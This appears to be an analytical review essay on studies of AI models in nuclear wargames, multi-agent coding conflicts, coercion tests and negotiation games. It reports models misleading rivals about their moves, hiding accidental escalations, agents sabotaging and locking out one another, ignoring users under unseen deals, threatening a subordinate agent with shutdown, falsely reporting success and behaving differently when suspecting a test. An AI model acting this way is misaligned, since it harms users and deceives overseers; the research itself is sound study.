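The models chose from 30 options described in words. Each option had a number that the models could not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a full nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Zero meant returning all forces to their positions before the crisis. Conventional war went up to 100, a first tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was 850. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation.

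Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was the game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond warnings that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a plainer account of the study, says the losing models "escalated or died trying". Losing models did sometimes reduce the violence, but they never offered the other side anything.

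Using nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down either. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further, its rival de-escalated on the next turn 18 per cent of the time according to the paper's text, and 14 per cent according to one of its tables. Explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") worked somewhat more often, 27 per cent of the time.

The models could describe the escalation they were taking part in. In one game against itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral". On the same turn it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would encourage rivals everywhere.

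The 95 per cent figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike. Within games, nuclear use was not routine. Out of roughly 650 choices, the paper's table of reactions to nuclear use lists only 28 turns on which a model went to 450 or beyond and the game continued. That threshold also includes threats against cities, because they rank above actual tactical strikes on the scale.

### What a model announces and what it does

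Because Payne recorded signals and actions separately, he could measure how far a model's conduct departed from its announcements:

signal-action gap = value of the action − value of the signal

On turn 40 of a game against GPT-5.2, for example, Claude signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (a value of 175) but instead threatened to destroy major cities (850). The gap was 850 − 175 = 675, or six steps up the list of options. A negative gap means that a model did less than it announced. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled a direct nuclear threat (350) and then carried out a conventional assault (80), for a gap of −270.

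| Model | Actions close to the signal | Went further | Held back | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | −8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | +27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | +14 |

Gemini's average gap is small only because its departures in the two directions mostly cancelled out. It was the least reliable of the three.

When Claude's actions were below 200, they matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70 per cent of its actions went further than it had signalled. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it once they rose.

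Part of the pattern probably comes from how matches are measured. Payne counts an action as matching if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Most conventional options are 10 points apart, so a model could announce economic sanctions, carry out artillery strikes, and still be counted as matching. Nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so a change of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting by the action taken adds to the effect, since the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed what the model announced.

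It is also unclear how much a false signal could achieve. According to the paper's description of a turn, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a signal could mislead a rival only through the record it left for later turns. Claude's jump from 175 to 850 still didn't match its signal, but the signal did not falsely reassure GPT-5.2 on that turn.

### Accidents that only went up

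The game included random accidents to represent miscommunication or technical failure. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, a category that started with warnings at 125, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an option one to three steps more severe. The other side saw only the result. At a 10 per cent risk, a model that chose nuclear-level options on ten turns had about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

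There were 46 accidents, spread over 18 of the 21 games, and none made an action milder. Accidents caused two of the tournament's three full nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950). In the other, it had chosen a series of tactical strikes (725), which it described as limited to military targets. The program raised both to 1,000. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the prompt, whoever struck first would probably survive.

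The paper reports that GPT-5.2's two wars were accidents, but its totals still attribute full nuclear war to GPT-5.2 in 14 per cent of games. One passage also presents the jump from 725 to 1,000 as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint, although the model had both signalled and chosen 725, so its own signal-action gap was zero. The contrast with Claude, which never reached 1,000, is partly luck, because Claude often chose 850 and a two-step accident from there would have taken it to 1,000 too.

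The accidents provide one piece of good evidence for the pessimists. No model ever told the other side that an escalation was unintended, even though the model responsible always had that information and its prompt included a suggestion to consider sharing it. Some planned to profit from the confusion instead, and their rivals treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

### Restraint until the deadline

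Nine of the games had no deadline beyond the general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the model with more territory after a set number of turns would win. GPT-5.2's median peak, the middle value of the most extreme levels it reached in each game, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both groups.

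GPT-5.2's reasoning fits the idea that the deadline mattered. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. A final turn also leaves the opponent no chance to retaliate within the game.

However, the two groups of games told different stories as well:

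| Scenario | Deadline | What the prompt put at stake | GPT-5.2's peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies' trust | 125–250 |
| Power transition | None | Place in the world order | 175–450 |
| Minerals | 15 turns | All of the deposits, for one winner | 450–725 |
| Standoff | 12 turns | A vital territory | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | The government's existence | 725–1,000 |
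| First strike | 15 turns | National survival | 950–1,000 |

Payne never ran the same scenario both with and without a deadline in these 21 games, so the results can't separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. In the regime survival scenario, the models were even told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges the problem, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the likelier cause. The minerals and standoff games support this argument to some extent, since GPT-5.2 escalated sharply in both even though its country's survival wasn't at stake in either prompt. Repeating the alliance scenario a few times with a 15-turn limit would be a much better test.

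### Asking once instead of playing on

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models without an opponent. International relations experts wrote 76 short crisis scenarios, and the models recommended one of five responses to each: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which real country was making the decision and asked every version five times.

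Each of the eight models chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2, one of the eight, had used nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games, but it almost never recommended using them when asked a single question.

The researchers also added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4.2 percentage points. This gives some indirect support to Payne's view that the alarming stories alone did not cause the model's transformation, although reading one sentence about survival is very different from losing a war over 19 turns.

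The low rates could still add up to a large risk over a long interaction. Suppose each of two models had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on every turn. Over 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games, the chance that at least one of them would choose it is 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent. This calculation treats the choices as independent, which real choices aren't, but the models' answers did vary a lot. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others.

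### Three agents and one program

Wargames include attacks among the actions agents can choose. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment without that option, in which agents worked with ordinary software tools. The company says it ran the study because of something it had seen in real use.

Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, the server side of a web service, each in a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. They shared a machine, and each had enough control over it to interfere with the others. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

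The agents had incompatible instructions, since the service could end up in only one language, but nobody had told them to compete. When an agent found its work reversed, it quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. Agents running every model went on to sabotage one another by shutting down programs and cutting off access, and they disguised what they were doing. One copy of Mythos Preview considered locking the others out, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed that against an endless fight over the service.

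Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. It ended in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes were still unsettled when time ran out.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often apologised in writing, removed their sabotage, explained that their orders conflicted, and asked for a human to step in.

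This is the best evidence that the slide into conflict is not inevitable. But the 98 per cent measures how the episodes ended, and some of Mythos 5's truces came only after one agent had locked the others out and then restored their access. If real users had been involved, those lockouts could have done damage before the agent apologised. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

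A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several episodes, three Mythos 5 agents had users who wanted Rust, Go and TypeScript respectively. The agents agreed to write a version in each language and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed the contest knowing that Rust would probably win, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". When Rust won, the other two agents conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions under a deal those users had never seen.

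That may still be better than four hours of sabotage, and no ending could have satisfied all three users. But the agents chose speed as the criterion, and a user might have wanted Go because everyone on the team could maintain it. If the agents stop and ask, the users can weigh such reasons themselves. Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both endings, so the 98 per cent figure measures how often the agents reached a truce, but not how often they served or even consulted their users.

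The set-up made conflict likely because it gave the agents incompatible orders, powerful access and no supervisor. Opposed interests do not always lead to conflict. In pricing games from the same study, rival sellers' agents colluded almost at once. The three agents in each episode were also copies of one model. Agents that reason identically may reach a truce more easily, so Mythos 5's result may not hold against other companies' models.

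### Threatening a subordinate

Escalation can also be one-sided, when one agent depends on another that won't cooperate. In the Manager Coercion Bench, a test by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, a model works in an office and needs a small piece of work, such as a tidied data file, from an agent called Atlas. Atlas politely refuses every time. The model can write to Atlas again, report the task as done, or report that it failed. In the scenario, Atlas also faces shutdown if it doesn't perform, which gives the model something to threaten it with.

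The researchers rated the pressure in each message on a nine-step scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. Six models each had 30 conversations in every version of the test. In the basic version, the model was Atlas's peer and had no stated authority over it.

GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each made threats against Atlas's existence, in a combined 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally went no further than reframing the request, and the researchers report one such threat in 60 conversations, from a later repeat of the test. GPT-5.2 escalated to threats within four turns, while Grok and Gemini built up to them steadily. DeepSeek threatened Atlas in nearly every conversation but often went back to asking politely.

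Those four models threatened Atlas's existence more often as managers than as peers. In versions where the models could not see the pressure scale, the four did so in 166 of 240 conversations as managers and 109 of 240 as peers. The rate for peers was 45 per cent, down from 74 per cent in the basic version, where the models saw the scale and labelled their own messages with it. Seeing a list of threats may therefore have encouraged some of them, but the models still made many without it.

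Two of the models, Grok and Gemini, also lied about the outcome. When they had no way to report failure, each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When they had the option to report failure, Grok never lied and Gemini did once. Having that option did not reduce the threats.

The clean split between Claude and the rest may be partly due to the experiment's design. Atlas was a small Claude model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and among the other models, only Grok and Gemini also faced a version of Atlas from their own family. The result also doesn't show that Claude models are restrained in general. Sonnet 4.6 hardly ever threatened Atlas, but most of its episodes in Anthropic's experiment ended by force or never settled. In that experiment, a rival was undoing the agent's work, whereas Atlas only declined to help.

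The models may also have guessed that the office was fictional. DeepSeek was the only one whose full reasoning the researchers could read. It showed signs of suspecting a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer, but its threats stayed close to the maximum in both roles. Suspicion therefore can't account for most of DeepSeek's threats, though it may have encouraged some, because DeepSeek tended to threaten Atlas's existence when it suspected a test. For the other five models, the researchers had only their remarks, which are a poor guide to how often they suspected a test.

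## The view that the tests measure the game more than the model

Reports of these experiments often describe a model's character, calling one model ruthless and another restrained. Sceptics point out that researchers decided what each side wanted, which actions it could take, what each outcome was worth and how the prompt described all this. If those decisions produce most of the behaviour, we can learn little from a simulated nuclear crisis about how the same model would act in a different crisis, let alone in a purchasing negotiation.

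In Payne's nuclear tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when there was no deadline and lost all three when there was one. Someone who saw only one of these two sets of games could have named either model as the better strategist, depending on the set. Similarly, GPT-4o mini's success in the six-party scoreable games depended heavily on the reasoning steps in its prompt.

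### A crisis with and without an objective

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players were in charge of Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute and a military crisis under way. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Based on earlier studies, the two analysts expected the game to escalate.

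In the first version of the game, the players set their own goals and avoided war over several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives a game sets rather than from the model's disposition.

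They ran each version only a few times, so the result is little more than a reason to do a larger experiment. If the chance of nuclear use in the first version were 50%, three peaceful runs in a row would still happen one time in eight.

The game also differed from Payne's in how the players moved. Payne's menu listed nuclear strikes on every turn, while League and Dawson's players wrote their own moves and so had to think of a nuclear strike themselves. Only the objective seems to have changed between the second and third versions, so free-form moves evidently don't prevent nuclear use. But the menu could still explain part of the difference from Payne's results, and League and Dawson say they don't know which change mattered.

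### Three explanations of escalation

Payne argues that the cause lies in the models themselves, and that each has a fairly stable strategic personality. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and a co-author found that Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their results, and Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne sees strong parallels in the nuclear games, although those used newer models. Payne also suspects that training on people's ratings of a model's answers plays a part. That training can also restrain a model, since the version of GPT-4 without it was the most violent in Rivera and colleagues' wargame.

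Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept a defeat or stop a nuclear war after it starts. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if an enemy believes it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which leave little text for a model to learn from. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on Rivera's wargame, suspected something similar. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," a Cold War general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

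In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson saw France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This fits the same explanation, because the model seemed to be following the historical record instead of responding to the situation.

But the training text can't be the whole explanation. If League and Dawson used the same model throughout, its training text was the same in the two peaceful versions of their crisis as in the nuclear one. Models from different companies have presumably also read much the same public writing on nuclear strategy, but they behaved very differently in Payne's games. The game's objectives can't explain those differences either, because the rules were the same for every model. The most plausible account is probably that an order to win makes the literature on coercion relevant, and a model's later training affects how far it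 follows that literature.

### An experiment that would separate them

League and Dawson propose to take one crisis and one fixed version of one model, and to vary only the objectives and the format of the moves. The existing results fill three of the four combinations, but with different models and scenarios:

| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson: no war in two versions | League and Dawson: nuclear use |
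| Menu of moves | Missing | Payne: nuclear use in 20 of 21 games |

Nuclear use should rise from left to right in both rows if objectives cause escalation, and from top to bottom in both columns if the menu does. High rates in all four cells would count against both ideas and suggest that the cause is the model or its training text. League and Dawson estimate that the experiment needs a few hundred runs. With 100 runs in each cell, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a change as large as the one they think they saw. Running each combination with and without a deadline would also test Payne's idea about time pressure.

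This design can't separate the effects of the model from those of its training text, because it uses only one model, trained on one set of texts. League and Dawson would later repeat the experiment with other models. A more direct test would be to train two copies of an open model, one of them with a large amount of extra writing about restraint and war termination.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a prompt's wording with less computation by asking for a single decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model advises a country that has armed its nuclear weapons against a rival that has none. The researchers write the first nine rounds in advance and ask the model only for the tenth, changing only the language of the prompt. The fixed history rules out differences caused by earlier choices, but the design can't show how a model gets into such a crisis.

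### Fifty words in an 1,800-word prompt

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's wargame with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. With one addition, they instructed each nation's agent to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks disappeared. A summary of escalation research of about the same length cut the score by only 8 per cent.

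They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48 per cent with the same prompt. Rivera and colleagues had set it to 1 for all but one of their models, which may explain some of the sudden escalations they reported.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the military use of language models are premature. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, which comes from one small model and ten simulations of each version. They also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their objectives. And if fifty words can make a model much less violent, fifty careless or hostile words might make it more violent.

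### Experts and models in the same wargame

Few of these studies show how people would have behaved under the same rules. An early exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 21 teams, made up of 107 national security experts, advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated whole teams playing the same game, which had two moves and a total of 21 possible actions.

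GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Both models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but the second move showed no clear pattern. So the comparison gives only limited support to the claim that models are more warlike than people.

Instructions also had some odd effects. The president's orders were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order of importance. Adding these orders to the prompt made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games out of every 100. It also lowered GPT-4's likelihood of choosing each of two options for holding fire by 24 percentage points. Asking a model to simulate a discussion among the team before deciding made its choices more aggressive, and so closer to the experts' choices.

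Yet describing everyone on a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference. Both models are very old, and a current one would probably follow such a description. Even so, researchers can't tell by reading a prompt which parts of it will matter.

### The same game with bigger numbers

Changing an objective changes what a player should do, so a model that then plays differently may simply be sensible. Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a better test, because a rational player should ignore it. If defecting saves you four years in prison, it does so whether each year counts as 1 or 100.

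Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tried this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt tells a story about a criminal interrogation and asks each player to keep its total penalty low. Both players get a penalty of 2 if they cooperate with each other and 6 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000, and had each model play against itself in five languages. These are the cooperation rates for the five main models:

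| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | Penalties × 1 | Penalties × 1,000 | Lowest and highest at any scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 68% | 68–87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 41% | 40–49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 65% | 44–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 40% | 37–45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 87% | 27–91% |

Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at the largest. A researcher using only one scale would have reported that Grok was selfish if the penalties were written as fractions and generous if they were written in thousands.

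With a sixth model included, players defected in all ten rounds in 21.3 per cent of agent-games at the smallest scale and 8.9 per cent at the largest. An agent-game is one player's ten decisions in one game, so every game counts twice. The share in which a player always cooperated rose only from 24.2 to 29.0 per cent. Gemini and Qwen went against the average trend, cooperating less as the numbers grew.

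Each player's prompt also told it to be either cooperative or selfish. Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when told to be cooperative and 80 per cent when told to be selfish. Han and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that, in a story about an interrogation, cooperating can mean helping the police. If so, the measure of cooperation partly reflected how Qwen understood a word in the prompt. Claude and Gemini responded to the instruction as expected at most scales, but when no penalty was above 1, they too cooperated more when told to be selfish.

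Han and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the effect of scale. The story and the line about character stay the same while the numbers change, so they may influence a model more when the numbers are tiny. Fractions may be rarer in training text, and models may process them differently. Companies also train their models differently, and models may have learned an exaggerated version of how people respond to higher stakes. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. It also used mostly small or mid-sized models, so the strongest models may be steadier, and each model played only against itself.

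### Stories, payoffs and survival

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories about serious risks. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. GPT-5.1 wrote the stories to fit six simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model each made one choice, without talking to each other. The pairs reached the outcome with the largest total payoff 61 per cent of the time.

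Cooperation depended heavily on the type of game, and also on how it was presented. Both copies cooperated in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas but in 77 per cent of the games of Chicken, where standing firm gives the best result if the other side yields but is disastrous if neither does. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the rate of jointly best outcomes in these two games fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A model may therefore cooperate much less in an abstract game than in a story with the same incentives.

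Even the order of the options had an effect. In some games, the two copies only had to pick the same option. Shuffling the options cut their success by 10.5 points on average, because some models had been relying on the order of the list.

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, ran repeated games with nine models in a test called MoralSim. Some versions gave only the rules, while others added a moral reason to cooperate, such as a contract to report earnings truthfully or a duty to protect users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more when given a moral reason. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's from 1 to 15 per cent.

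Every model also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, in which players pay into a pot that grows and is then split evenly. This may be partly because the public goods game lets players contribute a little, while the dilemma allows only full cooperation or none. All the models cooperated less in versions where the simulation ended early if a player's earnings fell below a minimum. This somewhat supports the suspicion that Payne's stories about national survival encouraged escalation, though losing a simulated business is a much milder threat.

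### What the game cannot explain

These two studies also contain the best evidence against the sceptics, because the models behaved very differently when given the same prompts. In Cobben's stories based on the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2 per cent of the time. The results weren't due to chance, since a model made its usual choice 92 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated a sample of the games five times with 13 of the models.

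MoralSim also weakens the idea that selfish play comes from the objectives in the prompt. Backmann and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, yet Qwen3 cooperated only 8 per cent of the time in the moral stories. The prompt did describe profits, which may have been enough to suggest a goal.

Some changes of wording have little effect. Backmann and colleagues reworded two of their prompts in three ways each, and the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 moved by only 1.8 points on average. The check was small, but it suggests that models respond more to what a prompt describes than to its exact phrasing.

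Han and colleagues found that the combination of model and payoff scale explained about three times as much of the variation in cooperation as scale did alone. A change to the game affects different models differently, so predicting how they will behave requires knowing both the game and the model.

### Real agents have objectives too

Defenders of the tests reasonably reply that companies and governments also give their agents goals and deadlines. A purchasing agent may have a target price and a contract that expires on Friday. An agent that advises a general would receive orders. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat a model's response to changed instructions as a result in itself. If a model turns to nuclear weapons when told to settle a dispute on its own terms, a defence ministry needs to know, because a government might naturally give that order.

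This reply works well for objectives, deadlines and threats to survival, but less well for the order of a list or the size of the units, which no principal wants to affect a decision. Even those effects could matter in practice. The number for a given price is more than a hundred times larger in yen than in dollars, and a firm would want its agent to bargain the same way in both currencies.

The reply, however, limits what researchers can conclude. Payne's results support the claim that GPT-5.2 escalated in several crises with a deadline, but not the claim that it is aggressive in general. A company that wants to know how the model would handle suppliers would need to test it with the company's own instructions. Laboratory results may also exaggerate how much instructions matter. In Project Deal, where ordinary people briefed their agents, asking for hard bargaining had no clear effect on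 prices.

### Models that suspect a test

Copying real objectives and deadlines into a game would not help if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this problem. Test prompts often share features that real requests lack, such as an unusually tidy scenario. If behaviour depends on any such feature, two models could act identically in every test but differently in use. Test results alone can't show whether a model is deliberately behaving well under observation or has, without any scheming, learned habits that apply only to test-like prompts.

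Models rarely write down such suspicions. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the reasoning of ten of their models for signs that a model had recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. The average rate was 0.34 per cent, and no model exceeded 2 per cent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that exploit loopholes in their tasks, also reports very low rates but treats them as a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. It cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some scenarios after Anthropic suppressed its tendency to voice such suspicions.

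That experiment suggests that some tests make models look safer than they are. Wargames could make them look less safe than they are if models treat the crisis as fiction, and names like Red and Blue make it likely that they do. Researchers could check how much this matters by running the same crisis twice, once as a game between Red and Blue and once as a realistic request from a staff officer.

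## Whether failures come from lack of skill or from disposition

In Project Deal, an agent sold a folding bike for $38 to a buyer who would have paid $65. The agent lacked skill if it couldn't work out how much the buyer would pay. If it did work that out and accepted a low price anyway, the cause was a disposition, a tendency to choose one kind of move even when the model could find a better one.

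Failures caused by lack of skill should shrink as models improve. A disposition learned in training may persist and do more harm as skill grows, since a model inclined to take all it can will take more once it bargains well. Comparisons between models fit both explanations. Newer models rarely accept a loss, and the newest Claude model ended most of its fights over a shared program in a truce, but more capable agents also took more from weaker ones. These comparisons can't separate the two explanations, because new models differ from old ones in both skill and training. Changing what a single model knows, how it plans or what its training rewards is more informative.

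### Knowing what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* varied what an agent knew about the other side's preferences. Two copies of the open model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and each copy had random private preferences. In some versions, one or both copies also got a ranked list of what the other wanted, with advice such as never to give away for free something the other side values.

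A score of 0 is the worst contract an agent could sign and 1 is its ideal:

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the buyer's gain isn't.

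The informed agents had understood the list of the other side's preferences in their prompts. Another model read each agent's private reasoning and recorded what the agent thought the other side cared about. By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents were right about 70 per cent of the time. The test was easy for them because they had been given the answers, but uninformed agents also beat chance by inferring preferences from the conversation.

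To find out what the agents did with this knowledge, the researchers measured how each new offer differed from the last:

- Concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms on which the agent mentions the other side's wishes
- Own gain = average of s × Δ over the agent's own most important terms

Here Δ is the change in a term, d is +1 or −1 depending on which direction the agent thinks the other side prefers, and s is the same for the agent's own preference. Suppose a seller shortens the delivery time by 0.2 of its range because the buyer seems to be in a hurry, and raises the price by 0.1 of its range. Its concession is 0.2. If its most important terms are price and trade-in value, and the trade-in value stays the same, its own gain is 0.05. The positive gain means that the seller asked for something in return for the faster delivery.

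The agents seldom traded a concession on one term for a gain on another. On turns with a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative, and when only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return. A low gain isn't always a mistake, since a seller that cuts its price to close a sale also concedes without gaining on another term. The final prices are better evidence. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got an average price within $1,000 of what sellers that got their way received. The final price also depended much more on the first price anyone named than on how much either side cared about price.

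In one version, agents had to write down what they would concede and what they would demand in return before making each offer. On turn 11 of one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in exchange for $7,000 for its old car. The seller replied that it could include accessories but needed the trade-in value to go back to $5,000. Each proposal was a reasonable trade by itself, but the seller ignored the down payment and rejected the $7,000 the buyer wanted, so the two offers did not build on each other.

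Writing down trades did not make informed agents' deals more efficient, and 20 of 100 negotiations failed, compared with 13 without the exercise. Giving both sides the list brought deals closer to the Pareto frontier, so the knowledge helped the pair find better trades, even though it didn't reliably help the agent that had it.

The researchers conclude that the models lack the skill to plan exchanges over several turns. But Qwen tended to withhold what it thought the other side wanted when it was the buyer and to offer it when it was the seller. A general inability to plan would probably show up in both roles. Qwen may have learned that sellers are obliging, which would be a disposition. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced Qwen, both sellers and buyers were accommodating, so the habit varies between models. Newer models may also make better use of what they know about the other side. In TERMS-Bench,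 Claude Opus 4.7 made full use of its counterpart's true limit once it knew it, though the two sides negotiated only over price.

### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues built their simulator for training as well as testing. It uses 2,332 products from Craigslist and Amazon and sets each side's secret limit from the product's past prices. On each turn, an agent reasons privately and can issue up to three commands, including one that looks up past prices.

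In the tournament described earlier, o3 as a buyer got 44 to 50 per cent of the surplus in its deals at every price level. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 17 per cent when the buyer's limit was in the lowest fifth and 30 per cent when it was in the highest. The researchers treat o3's steadiness as a sign of skill, because expensive goods leave more room for mistakes.

They then trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in two stages:

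1. Imitation. DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, and the Qwen models learned to reproduce its moves from a filtered set of transcripts.
2. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Each Qwen model bargained against GPT-4.1, making eight attempts at every sale. Training made the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A penalty kept the model close to its imitation-trained version.

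An attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is (R − group average) ÷ group standard deviation. The reward R is:

R = 0.5 × valid commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Consistency means not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already turned down. The surplus share is 0 without a deal.

Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in the deals they made, and reinforcement learning brought it back to about where it started. But those shares leave out failed negotiations. Multiplying them by the deal rate gives each side's portion of all the surplus available in sales against GPT-4.1:

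| Trained agent | Deal rate | Its surplus | GPT-4.1's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, untrained | 53.5% | 12.0% | 41.5% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 69.8% | 28.5% | 41.3% |
| 14B seller, untrained | 97.3% | 38.3% | 59.0% |
| 14B seller, after imitation | 49.3% | 25–34% | 16–24% |
| 14B seller, after both stages | 99.0% | 39.8% | 59.2% |

The ranges use the lowest and highest shares that any imitation-trained seller got at any price level.

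Imitation seems to have made the 8B buyer more skilled. It closed more deals and kept a larger share of each, while GPT-4.1 lost almost nothing overall, so the two together gained. The 14B seller could already close deals, and the same training taught it to hold out for better terms. Half its negotiations then failed, which left both sides worse off.

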